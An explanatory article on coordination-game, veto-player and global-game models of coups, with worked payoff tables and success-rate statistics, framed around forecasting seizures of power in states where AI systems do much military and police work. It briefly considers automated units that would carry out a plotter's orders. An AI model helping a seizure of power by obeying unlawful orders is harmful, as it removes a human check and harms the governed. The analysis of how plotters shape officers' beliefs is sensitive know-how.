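# Coordination-game and veto-player models of coups, and whether they can forecast seizures of power in automated states

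## What a coup is and how a model can forecast one

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the state's leader. A small group usually plans it in secret, and once that group moves, the rest of the armed forces may have only hours to decide whether to join, resist or wait. Political scientists and economists have built two families of models to explain the outcome. In coordination-game models, each officer tries to guess which side the other officers will take and joins it. In veto-player models, the modeller counts the people and institutions who could stop the seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. Both assume that people do the state's soldiering, policing and paperwork. If AI systems take over part of that work, some of the people who might have refused will no longer be there, and whether either kind of model can still forecast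 coups is an open question.

### Attempts, successes and self-coups

Researchers who study coups statistically tend to start from the list in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which defines a coup attempt as any illegal and overt move, violent or not, by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. The target has to be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations counts as a mutiny. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, which excludes popular uprisings, insurgencies and invasions such as the one in which Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. Civilians in government qualify. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the military. A definition limited to soldiers would miss cases like his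 and make coups look more successful than they are.

"Overt" excludes plots and rumours, which the press often misses and governments have a motive to invent as a pretext for repression. Powell and Thyne therefore include an event only if somebody made a visible move to take power.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup failed by this rule because the plotters kept Mikhail Gorbachev from power for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead judge success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but that requires knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always profess to want democracy. On their current data page, Powell and Thyne also count power held by the perpetrators' agents.

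On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani's junta across the capital for several hours, until the defence ministry announced that it was back in control, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Tchiani had himself taken power in a coup in 2023, but the 2026 fighting still counts as a coup attempt because he was the sitting executive. A year before it, soldiers at a garrison in Termit had mutinied over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The mutiny was a grave breach of discipline, but it was not a coup attempt because the soldiers did not try to unseat Tchiani.

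Powell and Thyne list 457 coup attempts in 94 states from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Africa and the Americas account for about two thirds of the attempts and Europe for 2.6 percent. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become much rarer since. The success rate has fluctuated but has not declined with them, and it rose in the period from 2003 to 2010, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. The overall success rate has changed little since then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total number of attempts since 1950 at more than 490, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which draws on the same data, gives 245 removals by coup up to 2024.

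The success rate of "about half" covers only attempts that reached the open, and it depends on which events are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, another registry, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent if conspiracies are excluded and 41 percent if they are counted as failures. The lower figure is closer to what a forecaster needs to estimate how often plots end in a change of ruler, but even that is too high if many plots never come to light.

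Powell and Thyne also remove 52 events in which the leader was the perpetrator. These are self-coups, in which a leader lawfully in office seizes power that the law does not give. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and distinguishes them from slow takeovers because they are sudden and illegal. John Chin and Joe Wright, who help compile another dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that a president who gets the legislature and the courts to approve an extra term may damage democracy but has not staged a self-coup, because the procedure was lawful.

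They were writing days after South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to shut down the National Assembly. The troops were slow to arrive, and civilians blocked them from the main hall. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after issuing it. According to the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2025), some soldiers stalled or refused orders, while significant parts of the deployed units complied.

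Yoon's failure was unusual. Chin and Wright record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and more than four in five succeeded. Applying the one-half success rate for ordinary coups to a sitting president's attempt therefore sets the odds far too low. The gap is unsurprising, since officials are already in the habit of obeying a sitting leader's orders.

### Two officers and a payoff table

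Suppose two officers, A and B, each command half of the capital's garrison, and a coup succeeds only if both join. An officer who joins gains a benefit *b* if the coup succeeds and suffers a penalty *k* (prison, exile or execution) if it fails. An officer who stays out gets a payoff of zero. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | *b*, *b* | −*k*, 0 |
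| **A stays out** | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what enough of the others do. If A expects B to join, joining brings *b* and staying out brings nothing, so A joins. If A expects B to stay out, joining brings −*k*, so A stays out. B reasons in the same way. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both officers join and one in which both stay out. In each, neither officer can gain by changing only their own choice.

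Between the two lies a tipping point in A's beliefs. If A thinks B will join with probability *p*, joining is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, and that is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*b* + *k*). With a cost three times the benefit, A has to be more than 75 percent sure of B. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which both officers choose at random with exactly that probability, but the slightest shift in either one's confidence tips both of them to one side.)

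The table reflects how much the officers like the government only through *b*. Both officers may detest it and still stay in barracks for years. Little (2017) builds a theory of coups on this point. Once a regime has survived an early attempt, every officer knows that it is fairly strong and that the others know it too. Each may then refrain from rebelling, however dissatisfied, because each expects the rest to refrain.

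Little's argument depends on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose A learns in confidence that B will join a coup if A does. B doesn't know that A has heard this, so B may still expect A to stay out. A can work this out, and so has reason to doubt that B will join. A private note to B helps, but A can't be sure it arrived, and B can't be sure A knows it did. Each further message resolves one doubt but leaves another. An announcement to both of them in the same room resolves all these doubts at once.

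According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume, writing in 1740, was perhaps the first to make the role of mutual knowledge in coordination explicit. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, reviewed in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, applies this idea to coups.

Both equilibria remain even if *b*, *k* and the rules are all common knowledge. Someone who knew every number in the table could predict that the officers will probably act alike, but not which way they will act. To get a probability from the game, a modeller has to add an assumption about what the officers believe.

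The other family of models is about veto players, the people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop a change, in this case a seizure of power. If GIGA is right that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces, South Korea's security forces were collectively a veto player in December 2024. Officers can give tacit support without joining the self-coup, by standing aside.

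### Country traits or decision-makers

Most published work on coup risk models neither beliefs nor refusals. It uses what economists call a reduced-form model, a statistical model that links country traits to coups without representing anyone's decision. For every country and year, the researcher records such things as economic performance, the durability of the regime and the organisation of the military, and then fits a formula of the general shape

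Pr(attempt) = *F*(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …),

where the *x*'s are the traits, the β's are weights chosen to match the historical record, and *F* is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Country traits go in and a probability comes out. For a state that resembles those in the record, this can be a perfectly good way to forecast, and it spares the forecaster any theory about what goes on in an officer's head.

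The weakness of a reduced-form model is that several explanations can fit the same weights. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the long decline in coup attempts as an example. Regimes may have become stronger, the rewards of rebellion may have shrunk, officers' information may have changed, or the means of coordinating may have changed. A reduced-form estimate offers little help in choosing among these. The paper instead fits a game to real coups, in which potential participants weigh what they would gain from a coup against the chance that enough others will join. In this structural model, the parameters come from an explicit theory of choice, so a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed.

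A mechanism-based forecast depends on assumptions about who decides, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose, and any of these can be wrong. Baker and colleagues themselves cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for the sort of reasoning their model assumes. In an ordinary state with decades of comparable history, the cruder formula may well forecast better.

The case for modelling the mechanism rests on automated states, which have no such history. An automated state here is one in which AI systems do a substantial share of military, police or administrative work. The automated share, α, is the fraction of coercive or administrative weight, from 0 to 1, that such systems carry instead of people. Weight differs from headcount because a few systems that control the armoury doors may matter more than a thousand that process fishing licences. A state can be automated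 regardless of who commands the systems or whether they would obey an unlawful order.

In the historical record, armies with great firepower also had many soldiers, each of whom could refuse, defect or talk. The weight a reduced-form model fits to military size therefore reflects both firepower and the number of soldiers. When α is high, an army might have the same firepower with a tenth of the soldiers. The model will still produce a forecast for that army, but no past case supports it.

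In the two-officer game, by contrast, automation can be modelled by replacing B with an automated unit. If the unit carries out whatever A orders, A no longer has to guess what B will do and gains *b* for certain by joining. If the unit reliably refuses to take part in a coup, A loses *k* for certain by joining. Only a model that already has a decision-maker in B's place can represent this difference.

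### Two probabilities

The quantity to forecast is the chance that somebody seizes power in a given state in a given year. Leaving aside years with more than one attempt, it is the product of two factors:

Pr(seizure) = Pr(attempt) × Pr(success given an attempt).

The Powell and Thyne data contain 457 coup attempts over 61 years, or about 7.5 a year. If there were about 150 states, the average state faced an attempt in about 5 percent of years and a successful one in about 2.5 percent. Few states are close to this average, because attempts cluster heavily in some countries and decades.

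Baker and colleagues note that coup attempts have become rarer, while their success rate has stayed comparatively stable. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, suggests that this is because plotters wait, then act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate then reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of the strength of the governments they attack. If that is right, it would be a mistake to give even odds to a coup against a well-guarded government that nobody has dared to attack, because the one-half success rate comes only from cases where somebody thought a coup was worth trying.

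By the same reasoning, a forecaster should watch how often coups are attempted as a state automates, as well as how often attempts succeed. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 2 percent a year and half of all attempts succeed, so the chance of a seizure is 1 percent a year. Automation then makes seizures easier, so plotters who would have waited act now, and the chance of an attempt rises to 4 percent a year. Half of all attempts still succeed, because the new plotters strike as soon as their odds are acceptable. The chance of a seizure has doubled to 2 percent a year.

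## How officers decide whether to join a coup

The payoff table for the two officers has two equilibria, and the officers can't work out from it which one to expect. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that real officers look for signs of what the rest of the army will do, and that a coup succeeds when the plotters control those signs. He offers this view as an alternative to two others, which liken a coup to a battle or an election.

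Both sides in a coup hope to govern the country afterwards, so they hold back force that they would use against a foreign enemy, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Firepower and tactics therefore matter less than they would in a battle. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* comes closest to treating a coup as a battle. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, which suggests that the side with more sympathisers does not simply win, as it would in an election among officers.

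Officers feared ending up on the losing side and dragging the country into civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh gives the Spanish Civil War, which began as a coup that neither side could finish, as an example of the kind of outcome officers fear. Some officers say they backed the side that was starting to win even though they would have preferred the other.

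Singh models this choice as a battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be, as Rutgers political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Suppose officer A prefers the government and officer B prefers the plotters. A's payoff is 2 if both back the government, 1 if both back the coup, and 0 if they take opposite sides and their units fight. If A thinks B will back the coup with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is *q* from backing the coup and 2(1 − *q*) from backing the government. A therefore joins the coup, despite preferring the government, if *q* is above two thirds. If A had preferred the plotters by the same margin, A would join if *q* were above one third.

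Political sympathies move the threshold in this game, but a strong enough belief that B will join can outweigh them, unless A would rather fight than live under the plotters. In that case, a joint coup is worth less than zero to A, and A stays loyal even if B is certain to join. Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, thinks the theory rests on the opposite assumption, that officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs.

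### Making a fact

Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact". The plotters begin by making it unclear who is in charge. They occupy places that people associate with the state, such as the parliament building. Occupying it has no tactical value but shows that the government has lost control of its capital. They also seize the main broadcaster and shut down the stations they aren't using.

Next the plotters announce that the coup has already succeeded, that the whole military supports it and that any resistance is small and futile. This is usually false when they say it. As Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, a coup is a struggle between factions of the military, so plotters who claim to speak for "the military" are bluffing.

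A unit commander who hears the plotters announce that resistance is futile can't check the claim, but knows that the other commanders have heard it too and face the same choice. If most of them are likely to fall in line, resisting alone means losing and getting soldiers killed for nothing. So the commander joins or stands aside, the others do the same for the same reason, and resistance does become futile.

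The announcement has to become common knowledge among the officers. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh doubted that Twitter could create this common knowledge when Venezuela's opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for an uprising that year. An officer who reads a tweet doesn't know how many other officers have seen it. Few officers are likely to follow an opposition leader's account, since doing so could mark them as traitors. Even a viral post spreads too slowly for a coup that may last only a few hours.

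Anyone who captures a studio can claim victory, so listeners also need a reason to believe the claim. A general who appears on screen under his own name risks prison or worse if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects to win. Guaidó had only low-ranking soldiers standing behind him. Governments can use the same technique. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos put on his uniform and medals and denounced a coup on television, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

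*The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) describes a coup of each kind in Turkey in the early 1960s. On 27 May 1960, some 40 to 50 officers, mostly of middle rank, took the main government buildings in Ankara and the only radio station within a few hours, and announced their takeover at 4.36 a.m. The chief of the general staff opposed them, and the general commanding the Third Army in distant Erzurum did not take a side until the last moment, but they won with almost no casualties. In February 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. The chief of the general staff, the prime minister and most of the armed forces firmly opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war.

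### Interviews, statistics and the Soviet coup

Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded, and looked for what the successful ones had in common. He also spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten attempts in Ghana, and his book closely examines seven Ghanaian attempts. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016) quotes his definition, which, unlike Powell and Thyne's, requires some part of the military, police or security forces to participate.

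The statistics are mainly evidence against the idea that a coup resembles an election. In a 2014 article for Good Authority, Singh reported that coups were no less likely to succeed against democracies, one-party regimes or governments with fast-growing economies, though one might expect all of these to have more support. He concedes that this evidence is indirect, because most countries have no continuous polling. Economic growth is a crude measure of public support for a government, and an even cruder measure of support among its officers.

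The interviews get closer to what officers were thinking, but an officer who changed sides has good reason to say afterwards that he did it to spare his soldiers. Some plotters persuaded Singh that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he later learned that they had started plotting years earlier. Orbach notes that seven of the eight cases in the book come from Ghana, and that a list starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan.

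The eighth case, the Soviet coup of August 1991, is a harder test. The military's top officers backed the plotters, who had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic and leader of the resistance. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

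The failure of the 1991 Soviet coup is strong evidence against predicting a coup's outcome by counting tanks. It is weaker evidence for the power of Yeltsin's messages, because the troops might have refused to attack the parliament even without them. In that case, the plotters correctly judged that their soldiers would not obey, and the messages only helped them reach that judgment.

### Why generals succeed more often

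Singh sorts coups by the rank of the people who lead them. The success rates are those that Hale reports from the book.

| Origin of the coup | Who leads it | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Usually generals | Almost 70% |
| Middle | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Just over 40% |
| Bottom | Enlisted soldiers, sergeants and junior officers up to captain | Under 30% |

Singh attributes the differences to each group's power to shape expectations. Generals can use their connections and authority to persuade other commanders that the outcome is settled, and if the top command is united, officers further down carry out its orders as usual. Colonels and majors command the fighting units but have no authority over one another's troops, so they need something like a captured radio station to reach the rest of the army. Captains and sergeants have even less standing with the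 officers they need to convince.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar gap in newer data, which cover 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It divided plotters by political standing instead of rank. Elite officers, such as service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and all other officers in 29 percent. Two coups by the same man can fall into different categories. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led Egypt's 1952 coup as a political outsider, even though a general took part. When he moved against that general in 1954, he was still a colonel but also a member of the junta, so the paper counts the second coup as an elite one.

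Sutton's simpler explanation for the gap is that senior officers control more force. Singh's categories partly counter this, since the officers who directly command the fighting units are in the middle group and still succeed much less often than generals. But a general controls force only as long as the units below expect one another to obey, so comparing ranks cannot fully separate the effect of force from the effect of belief. The gap may also reflect how much risk each group will accept, if Capozza is right that plotters wait until their prospects justify an attempt.

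### What officers learn from earlier attempts

Officers have expectations about one another before anyone makes a broadcast, based partly on past coups. If the last coup in their country succeeded, they have reason to think that the next one might too, and that their colleagues think the same.

Officers learn from a failed coup that the regime is fairly strong, as in Little's model. Suppose a coup succeeds only if a certain share of the army joins, and officers at first consider every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. A coup backed by half the army then has a 50 percent chance of success. If 40 percent join an attempt and it fails, the required share must be above 40 percent. A coup backed by half the army will now succeed only if the required share is between 40 and 50 percent, and the chance of that is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

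In Little's model, these lower odds are common knowledge because the failure was public, so even dissatisfied officers may stay in barracks. Conditions that seem to predict coups can therefore have an ambiguous effect among regimes that have survived their early turmoil. New regimes haven't yet survived that period and are prone to coups. The model also has equilibria in which officers attempt coups later, so an old regime isn't necessarily safe.

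*The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports that plotters there attempt coups either soon after power changes hands or when a leader has ruled long enough to become a lame duck. Little's model predicts the early attempts. It can accommodate the late ones, but what officers learn from a regime's survival does not explain them.

Singh and others have also observed a "coup trap", in which countries that have had coup attempts are likely to have more. This is compatible with Little's result, though the two seem to conflict. A government that survives a coup attempt has shown its strength, while a government installed by a coup has yet to do so and rules a country where everyone has just seen a coup succeed. In Burkina Faso, for example, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba overthrew the president in January 2022, and other officers overthrew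 Damiba eight months later.

Rabinowitz doubts that officers learn much from past failures, since they can blame the earlier plotters' incompetence, especially if a respected officer leads the next attempt. In the example above, if the 40 percent failed because their leaders bungled the operation, officers learn less about how many must join, and the chance of success falls by less. Singh, however, finds that the outcomes of a country's coups are linked over time. Sutton notes that Singh's statistics allow for lasting differences between countries, so the link is less likely to reflect only a permanent feature of the country.

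### Turkey, Ghana and the question of legitimacy

Rabinowitz's main objection is that plotters have sometimes captured the national broadcaster and still failed. On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet, but the coup had collapsed by the next morning.

In Hale's account of the night, the plotters gained little from their broadcast. They had kidnapped the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hoping he would sign their statement and read it on television, but he furiously refused, and the other captured commanders backed him. At TRT they forced a newsreader at gunpoint to read a proclamation from a "Peace at Home Council" whose members they did not name. They failed to capture the telephone company's headquarters or the facility that controls the television satellite, and many private stations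 stayed on the air.

Soon after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk on a smartphone that the presenter held up to the camera. He told viewers that the rebels were a minority in the armed forces and called on people to go into the streets. At 1.30 a.m. the commander of the First Army in Istanbul and the heads of the navy and special forces denounced the coup on television. Later, a retired brigadier general told some soldiers in an Istanbul street that the First Army's commander had ordered them back to barracks, and they went.

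Singh's answer is that the plotters had a transmitter but failed to convince other officers that the coup had already succeeded. A newsreader speaking for anonymous officers lacked credibility, and the plotters shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken on it. Viewers could see the anonymous statement and the rival channels before they knew how the night would end, so this explanation does not depend on calling the broadcast a bad one in hindsight. The plotters also had support among senior officers. Prosecutors later charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though not all of them were necessarily guilty.

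Orbach concludes instead that no one can monopolise information in a modern country and that Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is dated. He is right on the first point, but each side in Turkey still had to convince officers that it was winning, and the government did this better.

The Turkish coup is stronger evidence against Singh's claim that civilians hardly matter. He argued in 2014 that, with a few exceptions, coups end before the public can mobilise. In Turkey, crowds surrounded tanks and retook the TRT studios, and many conscripts fired into the air instead of at them. *Turkey* (2017), in the *Journal of Democracy*, attributes the coup's defeat partly to the ruling party's control of the media and its capacity to mobilise. The crowds also showed wavering officers that the plotters weren't in control. The theory can explain that effect, but a forecaster who watched only the army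 would have missed it.

The 1967 coup attempt in Ghana is a harder case for the coordination model. Singh argues that it nearly toppled the military government because the plotters controlled the messages and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. Rabinowitz points out that the attempt failed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters, and she concludes that loyalty outweighed coordination. The confusion may explain how the plotters got as far as they did, but it doesn't explain why they lost, because the officers who stopped them didn't wait to find out what everyone else would do. A few such officers in the right positions can end a coup that most of the army would have accepted.

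Rabinowitz also suggests that plotters may get access to a studio, and find a receptive audience, only because much of the army already regards the government as illegitimate. If the government is popular, no wording of their broadcast will help them. Singh replies that plotters give almost no thought to public opinion, and that officers rarely consider it once a coup has begun. But in 2022 he named legitimacy as one possible reason why established democracies and entrenched autocracies are less vulnerable to coups than the regimes in between, though he stressed that nobody knows the cause.

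Orbach's own research strengthens Rabinowitz's suggestion. In Germany on 20 July 1944, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them. Few officers believed this after learning that Hitler had survived the conspirators' bomb, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised with the rebel officers until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

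Neither case refutes the coordination theory. A Japanese general who privately doubted the emperor's divinity still had reason to obey him, because thousands of soldiers believed in it. Legitimacy can work through expectations, by settling in advance which announcements officers will believe and whose orders they expect others to follow. Singh therefore has to account for legitimacy, because the same broadcast could succeed in one country and fail in another.

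### What a forecaster should watch

Singh's theory indicates what to look for, but producing a probability also requires a formula for the tipping threshold. The plotters' rank and position matter most once an attempt has begun. In the data of Albrecht and colleagues, 48 percent of all attempts succeeded. A forecaster should raise the estimated chance of success to about 76 percent on learning that the leaders are elite officers, or lower it to 29 percent on learning that they are outsiders. This is much less useful before an attempt, because plotters hide who they are.

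The layout of a country's communications is easier to study in advance. A forecaster can count the stations and networks that plotters would have to silence, and ask who could address every unit at once. During a coup, the forecaster can watch for named senior officers on the air and rival channels that keep broadcasting. Singh considers violence a bad sign for the plotters, because strong ones seldom need it.

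A country's record of coups is public, but a simple total mixes events with opposite effects. Past successes should raise the forecast, while failed attempts against the present government should lower it, unless the plotters were plainly incompetent. Coups in neighbouring countries should count for less. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh looked at nine attempts within twelve months, six of them successful, and found no evidence of contagion among the countries involved, which were already prone to coups.

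## How private information turns the game into a probability

The officers' game has one equilibrium in which a coup succeeds and another in which it fails. A forecaster who measured the officers' payoffs more exactly still could not tell whether the chance of success is 5 percent or 95 percent.

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a solution called the global game, which drops the assumption that the game is common knowledge. Heinemann (2015) explains in *Deriving the Global-Game Selection in Games with many Actions and Asymmetric Players* that the players treat their game as a random draw from a larger class of games, and each gets a private, slightly inaccurate signal of which one it is. A tiny amount of this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to speculators attacking a currency. George-Marios Angeletos,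 Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan later used it to study the overthrow of a regime, and Baker and colleagues adapt that model to coups.

### From private signals to a tipping threshold

The army is assumed to be so large that no single officer's choice noticeably changes the total number who join. As before, an officer who joins gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, and an officer who stays out gets zero. Participation, *A*, is the share of the force that joins. Regime strength, θ, is the share that must join for the coup to succeed, so it succeeds if *A* is at least θ.

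A regime whose strength θ is at or below 0 collapses even if nobody joins the coup, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many officers join, and if they all knew θ exactly, the game would again have two equilibria.

In the global game, officers don't know the regime's strength, θ, exactly. They all know that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *z* and standard deviation τ. Each officer also gets a private signal of it, *x*, perhaps from the mood in the mess or the state of the unit's pay. This signal equals θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and a low signal makes the regime look weak.

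An officer with a signal far below zero is nearly certain that the regime will collapse whatever anyone does, and so joins. An officer with a slightly higher signal can infer that some colleagues have signals that low and will join, which makes joining attractive to this officer too. The same argument then applies to an officer with a slightly higher signal still. Similar reasoning works downward from officers with high signals, who are nearly certain that the regime will survive and so stay out. If private signals are precise enough, the two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, *x*\*. Officers with signals at or below *x*\* join, and the rest stay out.

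For any given regime strength, participation is then the share of officers whose signals fall below the cutoff:

*A* = Φ((*x*\* − θ)/σ).

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a point a given number of standard deviations from its mean. Φ(0) is 0.5, for instance, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Fewer officers see a strong regime as weak, so participation falls as θ rises. At exactly one value of θ, participation is just enough for the coup to succeed. That value is the tipping threshold, θ\*, and it satisfies

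Φ((*x*\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*.

The coup succeeds against any regime at or below θ\* and fails against any stronger one.

Officers with signals just below the cutoff *x*\* join and those just above it don't, so an officer whose signal is exactly *x*\* must be indifferent between joining and staying out. As in the two-officer game, that officer estimates the chance of success at *k*/(*b* + *k*).

We still need to work out what the indifferent officer believes about participation. We can picture all the officers in a line, ordered by how weak the regime looks to them. Everyone who sees a weaker regime than the indifferent officer does will join, so participation equals the share of the line on that side. But the indifferent officer doesn't know their own place in the line. The regime may look weaker to them than to most officers, stronger, or about the same, and when σ is very small, what everyone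 knew beforehand gives almost no help in telling which. To this officer, every position is therefore equally likely, and so is every level of participation from 0 to 100 percent.

If every level is equally likely, the chance that participation reaches θ\* is 1 − θ\*. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would give the officer a 70 percent chance of success. Setting this chance equal to the one that makes the officer indifferent gives

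1 − θ\* = *k*/(*b* + *k*), and so θ\* = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

In the two-officer game, the same reasoning gives officer A even odds that B will join. A therefore joins if *b* is greater than *k* and stays out if it is smaller. In the earlier example, *k* was three times *b*, so A had to be more than 75 percent sure that B would join. With even odds, A stays out. The global game thus selects one of the two equilibria in the payoff table.

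### The chance of success

An outside forecaster knows only the distribution of regime strength, and wants the chance that it turns out to be at or below the tipping threshold:

Pr(success) = Φ((θ\* − *z*)/τ).

Suppose that *z* is 0.4 and τ is 1. If the benefit and the cost are equal, θ\* is 0.5 and the chance of success is Φ(0.1), or about 54 percent. If the cost is nine times the benefit, θ\* falls to 0.1. The coup then succeeds only if a tenth of the force could bring down the regime, and the chance of success is Φ(−0.3), or about 38 percent.

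A ninefold rise in the cost seems to matter surprisingly little because, with τ at 1, the fate of many regimes doesn't depend on the officers. About 34 percent would collapse even if nobody joined, and another 27 percent would survive even if everybody did. No change in *b* or *k* could therefore move the chance of success outside the range from 34 to 73 percent. If τ is 0.2 instead, nearly all regimes lie in the contested range, and the same payoffs have a much larger effect.

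| | θ\* | Chance of success, τ = 1 | Chance of success, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost equals benefit | 0.5 | 54% | 69% |
| Cost is nine times benefit | 0.1 | 38% | 7% |

Baker and colleagues set τ to 1 when they fit the model to real coups. They describe this as a normalisation that fixes the scale of regime strength, not a measurement of how much regimes vary. A forecaster using their own guesses for *z*, *b* and *k* would still have to choose τ, and the table shows how much that choice can matter.

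The small-noise formula also makes participation all or nothing. When private impressions are almost perfect, everyone joins against a regime just below the threshold and nobody joins against one just above it. Taken literally, the formula implies that a failed coup never had any of the army behind it, though real ones often do. Moderate noise allows partial participation without moving the threshold much. With σ = 0.1, *z* = 0.4, τ = 1, and equal benefit and cost, the threshold is still about 0.50. A coup that needs 60 percent of the force then attracts about 17 percent of it and fails.

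### When both outcomes return

The single equilibrium depends on officers giving their private signals enough weight. If those signals are too vague, officers fall back on what they all know about the regime, and each can then predict fairly well what the others think. That is close to common knowledge, and it can bring back more than one equilibrium. Baker and colleagues show that with τ at 1 there is only one solution as long as σ is no greater than √(2π), or about 2.5. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, state the condition for any τ, and in the present notation it is

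σ < √(2π) × τ².

Above that limit there may be several equilibria or only one. Suppose σ is 3, τ is 1, and the benefit and cost are equal. When *z* is 0.5, the equations have three solutions, with thresholds of about 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86, and the chance of success is 36, 50 or 64 percent depending on which one the officers follow. When *z* is 0.4, there is only one solution, with a threshold of about 0.95.

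A σ of 3 means that private impressions scatter three times as widely as regimes vary, which is unlikely among officers who see their own army every day. Good public information threatens the single equilibrium more than poor private information does, because the limit on σ depends on the square of τ. If shared knowledge has narrowed regime strength to within about 0.2, σ must be below 0.1 for the equilibrium to remain unique.

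This matters for coups because a broadcast that reaches all the officers is public information. If they find it informative, τ shrinks for all of them, and the game may again have one equilibrium in which they join and another in which they don't. So the formula is better suited to the weeks before a coup than to the minutes after a broadcast, when Singh's questions about who is speaking and who else is on the air are more useful.

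People can also coordinate on public signals that contain no information. In *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017), laboratory subjects played a coordination game and saw random signals unrelated to the payoffs. When the signals were public and salient, the subjects used them to decide what to do. Officers in a coup may similarly treat the capture of a parliament building as their cue.

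Loyal officers also have a coordination problem, which the basic model leaves out, because a commander who defends the government alone may end up in prison. Tyson and Smith's 2018 article *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* models two groups: opponents who decide whether to rebel and adherents who decide whether to support the regime or desert it. The regime survives if its own capacity plus the support of its adherents exceeds the strength of the rebellion. Members of each group have to guess what the rest of their group and the other group will do.

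Tyson and Smith find that both groups respond equally strongly to public information, even if the adherents have much better private information. Well-informed adherents can't ignore a misleading broadcast that will influence the poorly informed opponents, because the adherents' own choice depends on how many opponents rebel. A government therefore can't secure its supporters just by telling them privately that it is strong, and has to tell its opponents as well.

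Multiple equilibria can also arise in the model if adherents provide a large enough part of the regime's strength. Each opponent then cares mainly about whether the adherents will desert, and that concern can outweigh the private signals that would otherwise lead to a single outcome. This condition is realistic because many governments threatened by coups depend heavily on a presidential guard or a few loyal brigades.

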